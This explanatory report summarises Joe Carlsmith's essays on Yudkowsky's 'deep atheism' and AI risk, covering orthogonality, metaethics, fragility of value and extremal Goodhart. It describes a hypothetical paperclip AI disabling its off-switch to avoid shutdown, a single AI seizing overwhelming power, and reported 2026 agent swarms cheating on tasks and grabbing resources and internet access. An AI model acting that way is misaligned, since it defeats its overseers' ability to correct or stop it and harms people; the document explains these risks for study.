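# Joe Carlsmith's essays "Deep atheism and AI risk" and "An even deeper atheism"

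## Yudkowsky's argument about AI and the start of Carlsmith's series

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published "Deep atheism and AI risk" on 4 January 2024 and "An even deeper atheism" a week later. They are the second and fifth essays in a ten-essay series about how agents with different values should treat one another. Both examine an outlook that Carlsmith finds in the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue at length that artificial intelligence could kill everyone. Carlsmith calls this outlook deep atheism, a basic distrust of both nature and intelligence. He explores its implications at length, including many views he does not hold.

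### The two authors

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose *Eliezer Yudkowsky* page describes him as a founding researcher of AI alignment, the field that tries to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. He has long been pessimistic about its prospects. On 1 April 2022, in what was ostensibly an April Fools' joke, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve alignment (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). In his 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large new AI training runs, including those by governments and militaries. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares thinks humanity probably has less than ten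 years left (Gioino 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*).

Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford. When he wrote the essays he worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation (now Coefficient Giving), whose *Joe Carlsmith* page lists him as a senior research analyst. His team's job was to write down and test the beliefs behind the organisation's priorities, especially those about AI. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, says he did most of his personal writing outside that job. He left at the end of October 2025, nearly two years after the essays, for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to work on the document that sets out Claude's intended values and character. That document, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), came out in January 2026, with Carlsmith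 as one of two lead authors. Sibarium (2026), in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, reports that he was still at the company in October 2026.

### The argument for AI risk

Carlsmith's essays are about the philosophy behind Yudkowsky's argument about AI. Carlsmith explained that argument most clearly in a lecture at Stanford in October 2024. The whole argument can be explained with one example, in which a company builds an AI and gives it a single goal, to make as many paperclips as possible.

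A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent values more. For this AI, the number is the count of paperclips. It would therefore prefer a lifeless world with two million paperclips to a world with eight billion flourishing people and one million paperclips. The AI has nothing against the people, but they are not part of its utility function.

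According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent's intelligence does not settle its goals, so a very intelligent agent could want almost anything. Greater intelligence therefore would not lead an AI to see that paperclips are a silly thing to want. Carlsmith gives the example of a chess engine, whose makers can improve its chess without limit and it will never stop playing to help the meek. He also offers a rough mechanical reason. A mind with values needs some way to sort states of the world into kinds and a link from that sorting to its behaviour, and an engineer could in principle link up any kind. Reflection would not help much either, because a paperclip AI reflecting on its values would spend the time on whether some odd bit of bent metal counts as a paperclip.

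Aaronson's blog post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which recommends the book of the same name, calls orthogonality one of the "crucial underpinnings" of the book's case. Orthogonality is a weaker claim than it may sound, because it concerns which minds are possible, not which ones companies will build. MIRI's current summary of its position, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), fills that gap by arguing separately that superintelligent AI is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals". People who have used a chatbot may well doubt this further premise. Patel began his podcast interview with Carlsmith by remarking that GPT-4 did not seem like a paperclip maximiser, since it understands human values and can explain what would be wrong with being one. A defender of orthogonality can accept this, because an agent can know what people value and not be moved by it.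 But the remark has some force against MIRI's further premise, because if a system already has a good representation of human values, training only has to connect that representation to what the system does. Whether training can do so reliably is an engineering problem that a thesis about possible minds cannot settle.

The next step in the argument is that an AI with nearly any goal has reason to seek power. Suppose the paperclip AI expects to make a million paperclips if it keeps running, but sees a 50% chance that its owners will switch it off before it makes any. Its expected total is 500,000. Disabling the switch would take the time needed to make 1,000 paperclips but raise the expected total to 999,000, so the AI disables it. The calculation is the same if the goal is to make stamps or cure patients. Having more money, computing power and freedom from interference also helps with nearly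 any goal. This is usually called instrumental convergence. The calculation assumes that the agent cares only about its total and has a real chance of disabling the switch without being stopped.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post for the first anniversary of the book of the same name, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) point to events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when swarms of AI agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access. This is fairly good evidence for this step, since nobody had told the agents to pursue those resources. It is much weaker evidence for the next step, which requires an AI that nobody can stop.

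Suppose the paperclip AI is good at AI research. It improves its own design, the improved version finds the next improvement sooner, and before long it can outplan and outfight anyone who opposes it. The slang term for such a rapid rise of one agent to superintelligence and overwhelming power is "foom". Bensinger and colleagues argue that nothing makes AI progress stop at the human level. They cite the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can practise against itself millions of times overnight, which nobody can do with a war or an economy. The example is therefore better evidence that AI can pass the human level than that it will progress quickly in every domain. Carlsmith calls very fast takeoffs "worryingly plausible". The argument would also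 work if a few AIs gained most of the power more slowly. It would need more support, if it worked at all, in a world where many AIs and human institutions kept one another in check.

If one AI ends up with overwhelming power, its utility function determines the future. The paperclip AI would turn the available matter, including people, into paperclips. Carlsmith uses "paperclipper", as this report does, for any agent whose ideal future would be worthless by one's own values, and he stresses that no one is worried about literal paperclips. He suggests imagining every possible arrangement of the matter in a room, sorted into good, bad and neutral. A few contain happy people, a few contain people in pain, and nearly all are neutral. An agent that steers hard towards a target picked without regard to human values will probably produce a neutral arrangement. Carlsmith calls this a hazy intuition,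 not an airtight argument. The argument also assumes a random target, whereas developers at least try to choose one. Yudkowsky answers that value is fragile and a near miss can lose almost all of it, a claim that matters most in the second essay.

### Whose values, and after how much reflection

"Worthless" in that definition means worthless by somebody's values, and philosophers disagree about whether there is any further standard. Moral realism is the view that moral truths hold independently of anyone's attitudes, so that cruelty, for example, would be wrong even if everybody approved of it. Moral anti-realism denies this. In *The despair of normative realism bot*, Carlsmith describes a demanding form of realism, which holds that moral judgements need facts "over and above" the natural world to make them true and that such facts exist. He rejects this view and considers himself an anti-realist.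 He writes that ethics is better understood as an especially general form of deciding what to do than as mapping some moral territory. Sibarium quotes a 2020 post in which Carlsmith grants that an AI which maximised paperclips at the cost of human life would do nothing wrong "in the eyes of the universe". He still objects to that outcome because of what he cares about, and he doesn't think his objection depends on moral truths that hold independently of anyone's attitudes.

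Orthogonality fits naturally with anti-realism but doesn't require it. Carlsmith notes in the lecture that some kinds of realism are compatible with his picture, because moral facts might exist and a superintelligent AI might fail to find them, or find them and not care. But if moral truth is independent of human attitudes, it might turn out that everyone ought to maximise helium, an uncomfortable possibility for realism that Carlsmith raised in that same 2020 post. *Ruling out Helium-Maximizing* (2021), a realist reply, rejects this possibility on the grounds that basic moral truths, if there are any, could not have been other than they are, so it is not clear that the helium view is "possible" in any deep sense. That may be right, but it will not reassure someone who wants to know what the moral truths are and isn't sure they do.

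People can plainly be wrong about what to value, and an anti-realist still needs to explain how. A man who dotes on a puppy without realising it is a simple robot has made a mistake by his own standards. The popular answer appeals to values on reflection, meaning what a person would value after learning more, thinking longer and resolving inconsistencies. On this view, something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, an idealised version of that person would value it. Carlsmith had leaned towards this view, and some time before the series he set out its problems.

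His main problem was that nobody can say which idealised version counts. This problem doesn't arise for the paperclip AI, because its goal is stored in one place, so its makers could increase its knowledge a thousandfold and check that the goal hadn't changed. Human beings have a tangle of habits, feelings, beliefs and half-kept principles, which idealisation is supposed to turn into a consistent set of values. Different processes of idealisation may well give different results, and there is no independent truth about which result is correct.

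Carlsmith illustrates this by imagining a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. It can explain the appeal to present-day Carlsmith only by saying that this is a bit like happiness, and it says that a field of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake by comparison. It is unclear whether the being has seen something precious or become an alien with his name. The same difficulty would arise with a novel that contained no falsehoods or bad logic but reliably turned altruists into egoists. An altruist who had read it would call the change an insight, while one who had only heard about it would call it brainwashing.

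Picking the right process by asking what the person would endorse on reflection presupposes an answer to which reflection counts. Asking what the person endorses now brings back the original problem. Carlsmith concluded that people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and can choose how much authority to give to various hypothetical selves, but beyond that they have to decide. The question of what someone would want on reflection may therefore have no single answer, even for one person. That is a reason to be careful with how Yudkowsky tends to describe human values in his argument, as if they could be written down as one function.

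### The series and its opening essay

Carlsmith, in *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, introduces the series as an inquiry into how agents with different values should relate to one another, and into the ethics of seeking and sharing power. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can.) The ten essays run in this order:

1. "Gentleness and the artificial Other", on meeting a new kind of mind.
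2. "Deep atheism and AI risk".
3. "When 'yang' goes wrong", on the wish to control the universe and the reasons people have learned to be wary of it.
4. "Does AI risk 'other' the AIs?", a partly sympathetic answer to Robin Hanson, who complains that people worried about AI treat it as an out-group and want too much say over future values.
5. "An even deeper atheism".
6. "Being nicer than Clippy", on tolerance, fairness and respect for boundaries as ways of living with agents who want different things.
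7. "On the abolition of man", about C. S. Lewis's charge that anti-realists who shape the values of later generations must be tyrants. Carlsmith mostly disagrees.
8. "On green", about an attitude of respect towards nature and tradition; the colour comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering.
9. "On attunement", about receptivity as a source of ethical knowledge.
10. "Loving a world you don't trust", where he says how much of deep atheism he accepts.

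Carlsmith warns that Yudkowsky's philosophy is only one route to worrying about AI, since a fundamentalist Christian or a solipsist can also prefer not to be killed by it. He thinks the technical and empirical question of whether AI will in fact kill people matters more than anyone's philosophical mood. He also cautions that he is often interested in where a set of ideas leads, whether or not Yudkowsky himself goes that far. Readers can easily forget this last warning in the two atheism essays, where Carlsmith spends pages at a time following reasoning he has not adopted.

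The opening essay, published on 2 January 2024, starts with what Carlsmith considers the shortest case for concern, which is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He admits that the logic is far from airtight, but he objects more to how much it leaves out. He thinks meeting a new intelligent species would also be an occasion for wonder, and he recalls wanting to ask GPT-3, an early language model, "what are you?" His model for approaching such a creature is the diver in the film *My Octopus Teacher*, who visits a wild octopus day after day until she reaches out and touches his hand.

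Carlsmith then turns to Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in an Alaskan national park, filming, petting and talking to them. He refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 one of the bears killed and ate him and his girlfriend. In *Grizzly Man*, the documentary Werner Herzog made from Treadwell's footage, one of the men who cleaned up the site says Treadwell had acted as if the bears were people in costumes. Herzog sees in the bears only "the overwhelming indifference of nature".

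Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to look for a fellow creature in the bear but wrong to count on the bear returning his regard. The blank stare Herzog saw in the bear is a poor guide to AI, because companies train their systems to seem human. A capable AI may be funny, gracious and deeply perceptive about the person in front of it without meaning well. Even if it is dangerous, there may be somebody there to sympathise with, since enemy soldiers have fears and families too. The analogy is limited because humans build AIs but did not build the bears, a limit Carlsmith mentions when discussing aliens.

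Treadwell's unfenced camp also illustrates what Carlsmith means by yin. He uses yin for receiving, not-doing and letting go, and yang for acting, doing and controlling, so putting up a fence would have been yang. He says that this usage is his own and drops much of what the words traditionally mean. Yin usually involves trust, because someone who cares how something turns out but leaves it alone is relying on whatever else decides the outcome, such as a bear, a market or another person. Carlsmith thinks both attitudes have their place. Through much of the series, he worries that people who think about AI risk in certain ways have almost no such trust, and so call for more and more yang.

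## The first essay: why Yudkowsky trusts neither nature nor intelligence

Herzog saw only indifference in the bears. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky sees the same indifference in nature as a whole, and in intelligence too. Carlsmith wrote "Deep atheism and AI risk" to describe that outlook and ask what could justify it. He never defines deep atheism precisely and explains it mostly through examples, many from Yudkowsky's essays and fiction.

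### Cruelty, death and failed parents

Yudkowsky has written about wasps whose larvae eat a living caterpillar from the inside, and about old elephants that starve after losing their last set of teeth. In his story "Three Worlds Collide", humans meet an insect-like species that eats its own conscious, suffering children. These aliens have reflected on the practice and approve of it, and their word for "good" translates as "to eat children". Carlsmith thinks animal suffering is an even clearer problem for belief in a good God than human suffering is. Believers often answer that people misused the freedom God gave them, but humans didn't cause the forest fires that burned deer to death millions of years ago. C. S. Lewis and the theologian David Bentley Hart resort to demons to explain such suffering.

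One of Yudkowsky's examples is partly wrong. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* he ridicules biologists who expected predators to evolve restraint in breeding so that they wouldn't run out of prey. He then describes a 1970s experiment in which Michael Wade kept flour beetles in separate groups and repeatedly bred from the groups with the fewest adults. According to Yudkowsky, the adults "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae" instead of evolving restraint.

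Selection did change group size. Wade also bred lines for large groups, and *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds those groups averaged 178 beetles, compared with 20 in the small-group lines. But when Carlsmith looked up Wade's paper, he could not find the cannibalism result. On average, adults in the small-group lines ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than the unselected controls, and at about the same rates as adults in the large-group lines.

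Wade found it odd that the small-group lines had so few adults when, on average, they did at least as well as the controls on every trait he measured. But the small-group populations differed significantly from one another on five of nine traits. Some were more cannibalistic than the controls, while others developed more slowly or produced fewer young. The populations stayed small for different reasons, which the averages obscured. Goldsby and colleagues state flatly that cannibalism was higher under selection for small groups, which is closer to Yudkowsky's version than Wade's averages are. The detail about female larvae seems to be a mistake, since neither Carlsmith nor a reader who went back to the paper to defend Yudkowsky could find it there.

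So cannibalism was one of several responses, though Yudkowsky presented it as the only one. His broader point, that selection favours whatever works, humane or not, holds up better. It can also explain why selection produces peaceful animals when peacefulness works better. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* (2022) defends the theory Yudkowsky was mocking. It describes how the animal breeder William Muir selected hens for egg production. When he bred from the best layer in each cage, he got birds that killed one another, and egg production fell. When he bred from all the hens in the best cages, he got peaceful birds, and production rose 160% in six generations. But wild predators have no breeder to choose among groups. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists the conditions that make group selection effective,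 such as small groups of close relatives, little migration and the complete extinction of groups that fail. Most biologists think these conditions are rare.

Carlsmith finds Yudkowsky's writing most powerful when it is about human death. Yudkowsky's brother Yehuda died at nineteen, and Yudkowsky wrote afterwards that he had not felt a moment of disbelief, because he knew what kind of universe he lived in. His religious family had to explain how a loving God could have done this. Yudkowsky would have called the death evil if any mind had caused or permitted it, but he thought no mind had. With no one to blame, he turned his anger into a wish to remake a world in which such things happen. At seventeen, he had written in much the same spirit that 150,000 people die each day and that none of these deaths is necessary.

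Yudkowsky's parents were Orthodox Jews, and when he rejected their religion he also stopped trusting the sanity of the people around him. He came to think that nobody starts to grow as a rationalist until they lose that trust. The rationalists are a community, formed largely around his writings, that tries to reason more accurately. He extended the distrust to teachers, scientific tradition and the rationalists themselves. Carlsmith suspects that many rationalists lost their trust over society's calm acceptance of death, and its lack of interest in slowing ageing or in freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Yudkowsky also has many complaints about regulators, housing policy and the handling of Covid. Carlsmith finds him more convincing about death than about which institutions are incompetent.

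### From shallow to deep atheism

Shallow atheism only denies that there is an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God. Carlsmith points out that many people who reject this God still revere and trust reality as a whole. Others put the same trust in science, a teacher or a community. A deep atheist tries to withdraw trust from all of these. Deep atheism therefore calls for yang, because someone who expects no rescue has to keep watch and act for himself.

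The scientist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, objects to the name because a person could believe fervently in a cruel or chaotic God and so be a deep atheist without being an atheist. C. S. Lewis came close to this after his wife died, when he feared that God was real and was not good. Albert Einstein was nearly the reverse, an atheist, or close to one, who was enormously confident that the universe was elegant and knowable. Nielsen considers "cosmic pessimist" as a replacement but sees problems with that too. His objection works against "deep atheism" as the name of an attitude, but it is weaker against Carlsmith's argument for that attitude, which has the non-existence of God as a premise.

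### The argument from priors

Carlsmith suggests that Yudkowsky's outlook comes from combining shallow atheism with scout mindset and a rule of thumb about priors. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before looking at the evidence.

If a perfect God made everything, then whatever exists has something good behind it, even when nobody can see what. Without God, a thing may still be good, but its existence is no longer a reason to think so.

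Scout mindset, the motivation to see things as they are and not as one wishes they were, keeps people from restoring the guarantee by hoping. Carlsmith calls it perhaps the only wholeheartedly yin part of deep atheism, since a scout tries to take in the world without influencing the answer. He doesn't think this is safe. Rationalists like to say that "people can stand what is true, for they are already enduring it", but he objects that a man with an undiagnosed cancer is enduring the cancer and not yet the knowledge of it. Knowledge has broken some people.

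A murder case illustrates the rule about priors. If any of a million people could be the killer, each starts with a one-in-a-million chance of being guilty. A detective who begins by asking whether Mortimer Snodgrass did it has skipped finding a reason to single him out. More generally, a claim that things are some particular way is probably false until evidence favours it. Yudkowsky thinks being good is a very particular way to be, so under this rule a thing is probably not good unless there is evidence that it is.

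Carlsmith illustrates this with a box of sand that somebody shakes. If only sandcastles are good and, say, one arrangement in a billion is a sandcastle, the chance of a good result is one in a billion. A bad result is also unlikely if badness needs a special arrangement of its own. The box will almost certainly contain plain sand, which is neither good nor bad. Deep atheists therefore expect nature to be indifferent rather than malicious, though indifference is still bad for anyone who needs a good result.

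If the sand stays the same but every arrangement except a sandcastle counts as good, the chance of a good result is 999,999,999 in a billion. Someone who thinks only the absence of suffering matters is in roughly this position, since most arrangements of matter don't suffer. Carlsmith remarks that suffering-focused ethics is therefore the optimistic kind, "at least before looking around". Yudkowsky's pessimism depends on his view that value is fragile, so that few arrangements have much of it.

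Carlsmith calls all this "far from a rigorous argument". He can't say exactly what makes one claim more particular than another. "Mortimer didn't do it" is also a claim about Mortimer, but it is probably true. If "particular" just means "improbable", the rule means only that improbable things are improbable. The sand analogy also has an important gap, because shaking a box makes every arrangement about equally likely, and forests, parents and hospitals didn't come about that way.

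Evidence can also quickly outweigh a prior. Hardly any arrangements of atoms are cars, yet anyone can recognise a car at a glance. If the police find evidence that is a hundred million times likelier if Mortimer is guilty than if he is innocent, the odds of his guilt go from one in a million to a hundred to one in favour. Yudkowsky could answer that people usually reach their cheerful conclusions through wishful thinking, not evidence this strong. Carlsmith accepts that this happens, but it is a claim about how people think, and it also needs evidence.

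### How much distrust the argument supports

A scout has to admit that reality could be terrible, but Carlsmith objects that this doesn't show it is. A scout could in principle look around, find sane parents and a competent civilisation, and end up 99.3% sure that all will be well. Yudkowsky looked and saw death, disease and incompetence. His pessimism rests on this evidence, and someone who reads the same evidence more hopefully may be wrong without being less honest. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky too often treats such disagreements as a failure to face facts.

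Vigilance also takes effort, as the writer Kaj Sotala has argued, and a bare possibility of danger may not justify it. The heroes of Yudkowsky's fiction check everything themselves, and Carlsmith sometimes finds it tiring just to read about them. Whether checking is worthwhile depends partly on who does it. If a father tells his child that the ice on a pond is safe, she should test it if she is likely to improve on his judgement, but the fact that fathers make mistakes doesn't show that she is. Carlsmith notes that one way to have nobody above you is to put everybody else below you. He writes that "sometimes the rational should stay as children", and he suspects that Yudkowsky's position rests partly on confidence in his own abilities.

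Nielsen gives the hopeful reading of the evidence in more detail, under the name "optimistic cosmism". He agrees that the universe as a whole looks indifferent or even hostile, but argues that it has many properties nobody could have taken for granted. Small physical systems such as human beings can discover simple theories that explain a great deal and use them to make their surroundings safer. Living things can maintain and copy themselves. Immune systems and courts are possible. Thanks to such facts, several billion people will eat more than 2,000 calories on most days of their lives and live past seventy. Nielsen can easily imagine universes in which none of this could happen.

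Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of that, since the safe places Nielsen describes are mostly ones that living things built for themselves. The two would differ over how long those places will last. Nielsen takes seriously Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, roughly that many civilisations will eventually discover a technology that destroys them. He says the prospect of artificial superintelligence is testing his optimism. He also concedes that only a fairly friendly universe could contain anyone to ask how friendly it is, which makes human success weaker evidence that the universe is friendly. And he doubts that the question is yet precise enough for science to answer, because friendliness is a natural notion for mammals and may mean little outside that branch of life.

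A different complaint is that trust and distrust are feelings people have about other people, so anyone who distrusts nature has already turned it into a person. On this view, deep atheism is a kind of theism in reverse. A properly deep atheist would stop attributing thoughts and desires to more and more things, starting with governments and AI systems and ending with the processes inside human heads. The essay's style invites this complaint, since Carlsmith calls nature a terrible mother who eats her babies for breakfast. But an engineer can distrust an old bridge without supposing that it means her harm, and the argument from priors requires only that kind of distrust, because it warns against expecting good results from a process that nobody has aimed at them. The complaint works better against the mood of deep atheism than against its reasoning, since it is hard to be furious with a universe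 that one doesn't believe is a person.

### Intelligence without values

Yudkowsky thinks an agent can use intelligence to remake the world, but he doubts that intelligence alone can show it how the world ought to be. By reasoning, the agent can learn new facts, find contradictions in its principles and better understand its own psychology. It can even decide to give up something it values, but only because of something else it values. A smoker who reasons his way to quitting, for example, already cared about staying alive. The idea goes back to David Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions, and it is the main support for the orthogonality thesis.

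Carlsmith thinks the most substantial opposition comes from philosophers who believe in moral truths beyond the natural world. He asks how such truths could affect what happens in a mind, and considers three answers.

Some realists would say that moral truths have no effect on anything. If so, evolution gave people their moral feelings for reasons unrelated to moral truth, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if those feelings were accurate. People and paperclippers would know equally little about right and wrong. This view gives no basis for predicting what advanced AIs will value, and Carlsmith considers it hopeless as an account of how anyone knows right from wrong. He adds that its defenders don't stick to it in practice, because they treat their intuitions as evidence and take other people's moral opinions into account.

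A bolder realist would say that reason gives access to moral truths and that grasping them changes what a thinker wants. On this view, sufficiently intelligent aliens and AIs should come to agree about morality, just as they would about mathematics. A paperclip AI would study moral philosophy, discover that friendship and beauty matter more than paperclips, and change its plans. Developers would not need reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers), because making the model more intelligent would be enough. Carlsmith notes that few realists would rely on this. Yudkowsky would regard it as another attempt to find a protector in the universe, with reason replacing God.

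Most realists want a middle position, on which reason reveals moral truths but does not make anyone act on them. Many people, for example, believe they should give more to charity but don't. An advanced AI might likewise know what is right and still make paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this position requires a delicate balance, since moral truth must shape what people believe without shaping what they want. It also offers little reassurance, because it leads to the same forecast for AI as Yudkowsky's view.

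That makes the bolder realism the only one of these views that the behaviour of AIs could really test. A superintelligence that understood ethics and ignored it would be strong evidence against this realism, but a kind one would be little evidence for it if its makers had trained it to be kind, because the training would explain the kindness.

Carlsmith also distrusts the argument, shared by theists and realists, that life would be meaningless if they were wrong, because a scout can't treat the awfulness of a conclusion as evidence against it. But realism still attracts him. His deepest moral experiences seem to him like perceiving something that was already there, and he thinks anti-realists have more trouble making sense of this than realists do.

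A reviewer writing two years later liked this part of the essay least, and thought Carlsmith had passed over the best version of realism. The reviewer treats moral claims as similar in status to mathematical ones. Numbers don't exist in a realm outside nature, and any advanced reasoner would probably come up with something equivalent to the natural numbers. Perhaps agents who reason carefully about how to live alongside one another would also converge on certain norms. This is a good answer to the charge that realists can't explain how anyone knows moral truths, since people do learn arithmetic, but it doesn't explain why a paperclip AI would be moved by what it learned. The AI could prove which norms careful agents converge on and then use that result to predict its opponents. The reviewer agrees that the proposal doesn't solve AI risk. The reviewer also doubts that argument can settle whether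 deep atheism is true, because so much depends on values and hunches that people can't fully put into words. The review advises ordinary people against trying to adopt deep atheism as a creed.

### What Yudkowsky still trusts

If nature is indifferent and intelligence is only a tool, it may seem surprising that anything good exists. Yudkowsky explains that evolution, without aiming at anything good, produced creatures who care about things. Humans evolved to love pleasure, friendship and one another's company, and these became what they call good. Carlsmith thinks this also explains why good things are so often close at hand, since people's values developed in the same surroundings they judge. A realist who says moral truth has no influence on the world has to attribute the closeness of good things to luck.

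The accidental history of his values does not make Yudkowsky think less of them. In one of his parables, aliens called Pebblesorters care only about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size, which turn out to be prime numbers. He says they are pursuing what is prime, not a rival theory of what is right. Humans, in his view, pursue what is right, which is the same on every planet. Intelligence becomes enormously useful again for someone who already has good values.

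This is why Carlsmith places him "on team humanity", despite his scorn for human stupidity. Yudkowsky has written that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it reliably inherit the details of human morals. He fears AI because he expects it to take control without inheriting them. His case therefore assumes that people's values are similar enough that a future shaped by "human values" would be good by each person's standards. Carlsmith doesn't examine that assumption in the first essay, but notes that it will be important later.

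## The second essay: whether other people's values can be trusted

The economist Robin Hanson objects to Yudkowsky's fear of AI. He argues that future humans may also have values unlike ours. In *What are reasonable AI fears?*, Hanson (2023) attributed people's readiness to treat AIs as an alien group partly to prejudice and partly to fear of change.

### Hanson's challenge

Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's challenge in the fourth essay of his series. People who worry about AI expect future AIs to be more likely than future humans to kill people and seize property, and to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson rejects both claims. He expects companies to design AIs to fit into roles made for humans, and he expects laws and social pressure to restrain AIs as they restrain people. He also argues that human values have changed enormously since ancient Greece and will keep changing,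 and he thinks competition, chance and technology drove most of that change, while reasoning drove very little. On this view, if AIs will be no stranger than our own descendants, fearing them more is just favouritism.

Carlsmith finds the part about AIs under-argued. An AI that does useful work in a human economy needn't have humanlike values, and laws may stop protecting humans once AIs hold most of the hard power. The part about humans interests him more, but he thinks it counts against Hanson's conclusion. If human values will drift until the future is worthless by present standards, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to be more yang and control the drift.

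Hanson asks whether people today are glad that the Greeks failed to fix the values of later generations. Carlsmith answers that nearly everybody is glad of whatever process produced their own values, and that even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be. He prefers to ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, once they understood everything. Perhaps someone could have explained to Aristotle why slavery is wrong. If so, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with the change in values.

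Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, repeated the challenge in response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He thinks their arguments "prove way too much" because they would apply to any division of future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them". If nobody can predict what creatures will want after training or natural selection has changed them, "we" should expect "them" to kill us, even if both groups are human. Some people replied that AIs will change faster than humans, but he expects culture to change human values quickly too.

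Hanson also suspects that a creature's training tells us something about what it will want later. Falk Lieder, commenting on Hanson's post, thought the human taste for ice cream was predictable, because evolution gives animals rough detectors for useful things and a new product can set them off. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism this way. Both may be right, because we can expect values to carry over to new circumstances in odd ways without knowing which ways. This applies equally to people's grandchildren and to AIs.

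Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, goes further than Hanson and asks how far people alive today could trust one another with the future.

### The fragility of value

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky welcomes the thought of a galactic civilisation full of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't share. He expects such a future only if those beings inherit most of what humans care about, and he gives three examples of what could happen if they inherited nearly all of it.

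A mind that lacked only boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. One that valued the feelings people enjoy, but not their connection to anything outside the mind, would feel that it had made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he isn't sure this last case is possible. He claims that some single omissions would destroy all value, not that every one would.

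Yudkowsky regards human boredom as one particular algorithm that evolution happened to produce, not something every intelligent being would have. He thinks most agents would explore only as much as was efficient, then repeat the best option they had found.

The AI researcher Katja Grace objects that these are very specific kinds of "slightly different". Human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face with no nose hardly looks like a face. Yet machine-learning systems that imitate faces almost never leave off the nose, and their errors are small and spread out. This is a good reason to doubt that a system which learns human values from examples would lose a whole dimension of them. It is less reassuring about what happens when the system acts on those values, because a face generator produces typical faces and doesn't search for the most face-like image possible. Yudkowsky worries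 about an agent that searches for such extremes.

### Extremal Goodhart

Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. Carlsmith considers extremal Goodhart, the version about extreme optimization, the nearest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility. Suppose the true utility function and a slightly wrong one mostly agree about the options people ordinarily face. A very powerful agent searches a far larger range of options, where the two may no longer be correlated. If they aren't, an outcome's score on the wrong function is no evidence of its true value, so you should expect even the highest-scoring outcome to be worth only what a random one is, which Yudkowsky thinks is roughly nothing.

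This report adds a small calculation, which is not Carlsmith's, to show what the argument depends on. Every possible future has a true value U, drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). The slightly wrong target gives it the score V = U + E, where E is an error independent of U. An agent finds a future with a very high score v, and we want to know how much true value to expect it to have.

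Suppose first that the errors also follow a standard normal distribution. U and E then have the same distribution, so each contributes half the score on average, and the expected true value is v/2. Optimizing the score instead of the true value wastes half the effort, but more optimization always raises the expected true value.

Now suppose that the errors follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom. This distribution is also bell-shaped, but very large errors are much more common, so a huge score is almost certainly the result of a huge error. A future with true value u gets a score of v if its error is v − u. For large v, an error of v − u is about 1 + 4u/v times as likely as an error of v. Weighting u by that factor and averaging over the normal distribution of true values gives an expected true value of about 4/v, which shrinks as the score rises.

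| Score v on the wrong target | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, t-distributed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With t-distributed errors, a little optimization helps, but a lot of it loses the gain. The target can be slightly wrong in both cases, so whether value collapses depends on how common enormous errors are. Carlsmith leaves this open, writing that the argument needs to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks down, and that it is not an airtight case for needing exactly the right utility function. The calculation also makes the favorable assumption that errors are independent of true value. If the wrong target rewards something that uses up what the true one needs, the outcome could be worse than random.

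For two people, U can stand for what one values and V for what the other would maximise. Their everyday agreement is only weak evidence that they would agree about extreme outcomes. It matters more whether one of them would rate some possible futures astronomically high for reasons the other doesn't care about.

### From AIs to other people

Carlsmith has friends who would be content to repeat the best experience forever, or to have wonderful experiences in a machine with no contact with reality. Yudkowsky uses both as examples of how to destroy all value. If the friends would still hold these views on reflection, they are paperclippers relative to Yudkowsky, meaning he would find their ideal futures worthless. Carlsmith dislikes experience machines himself, but he would give up a lot to get them instead of paperclips, so he doesn't agree that his friends' ideal futures are worthless.

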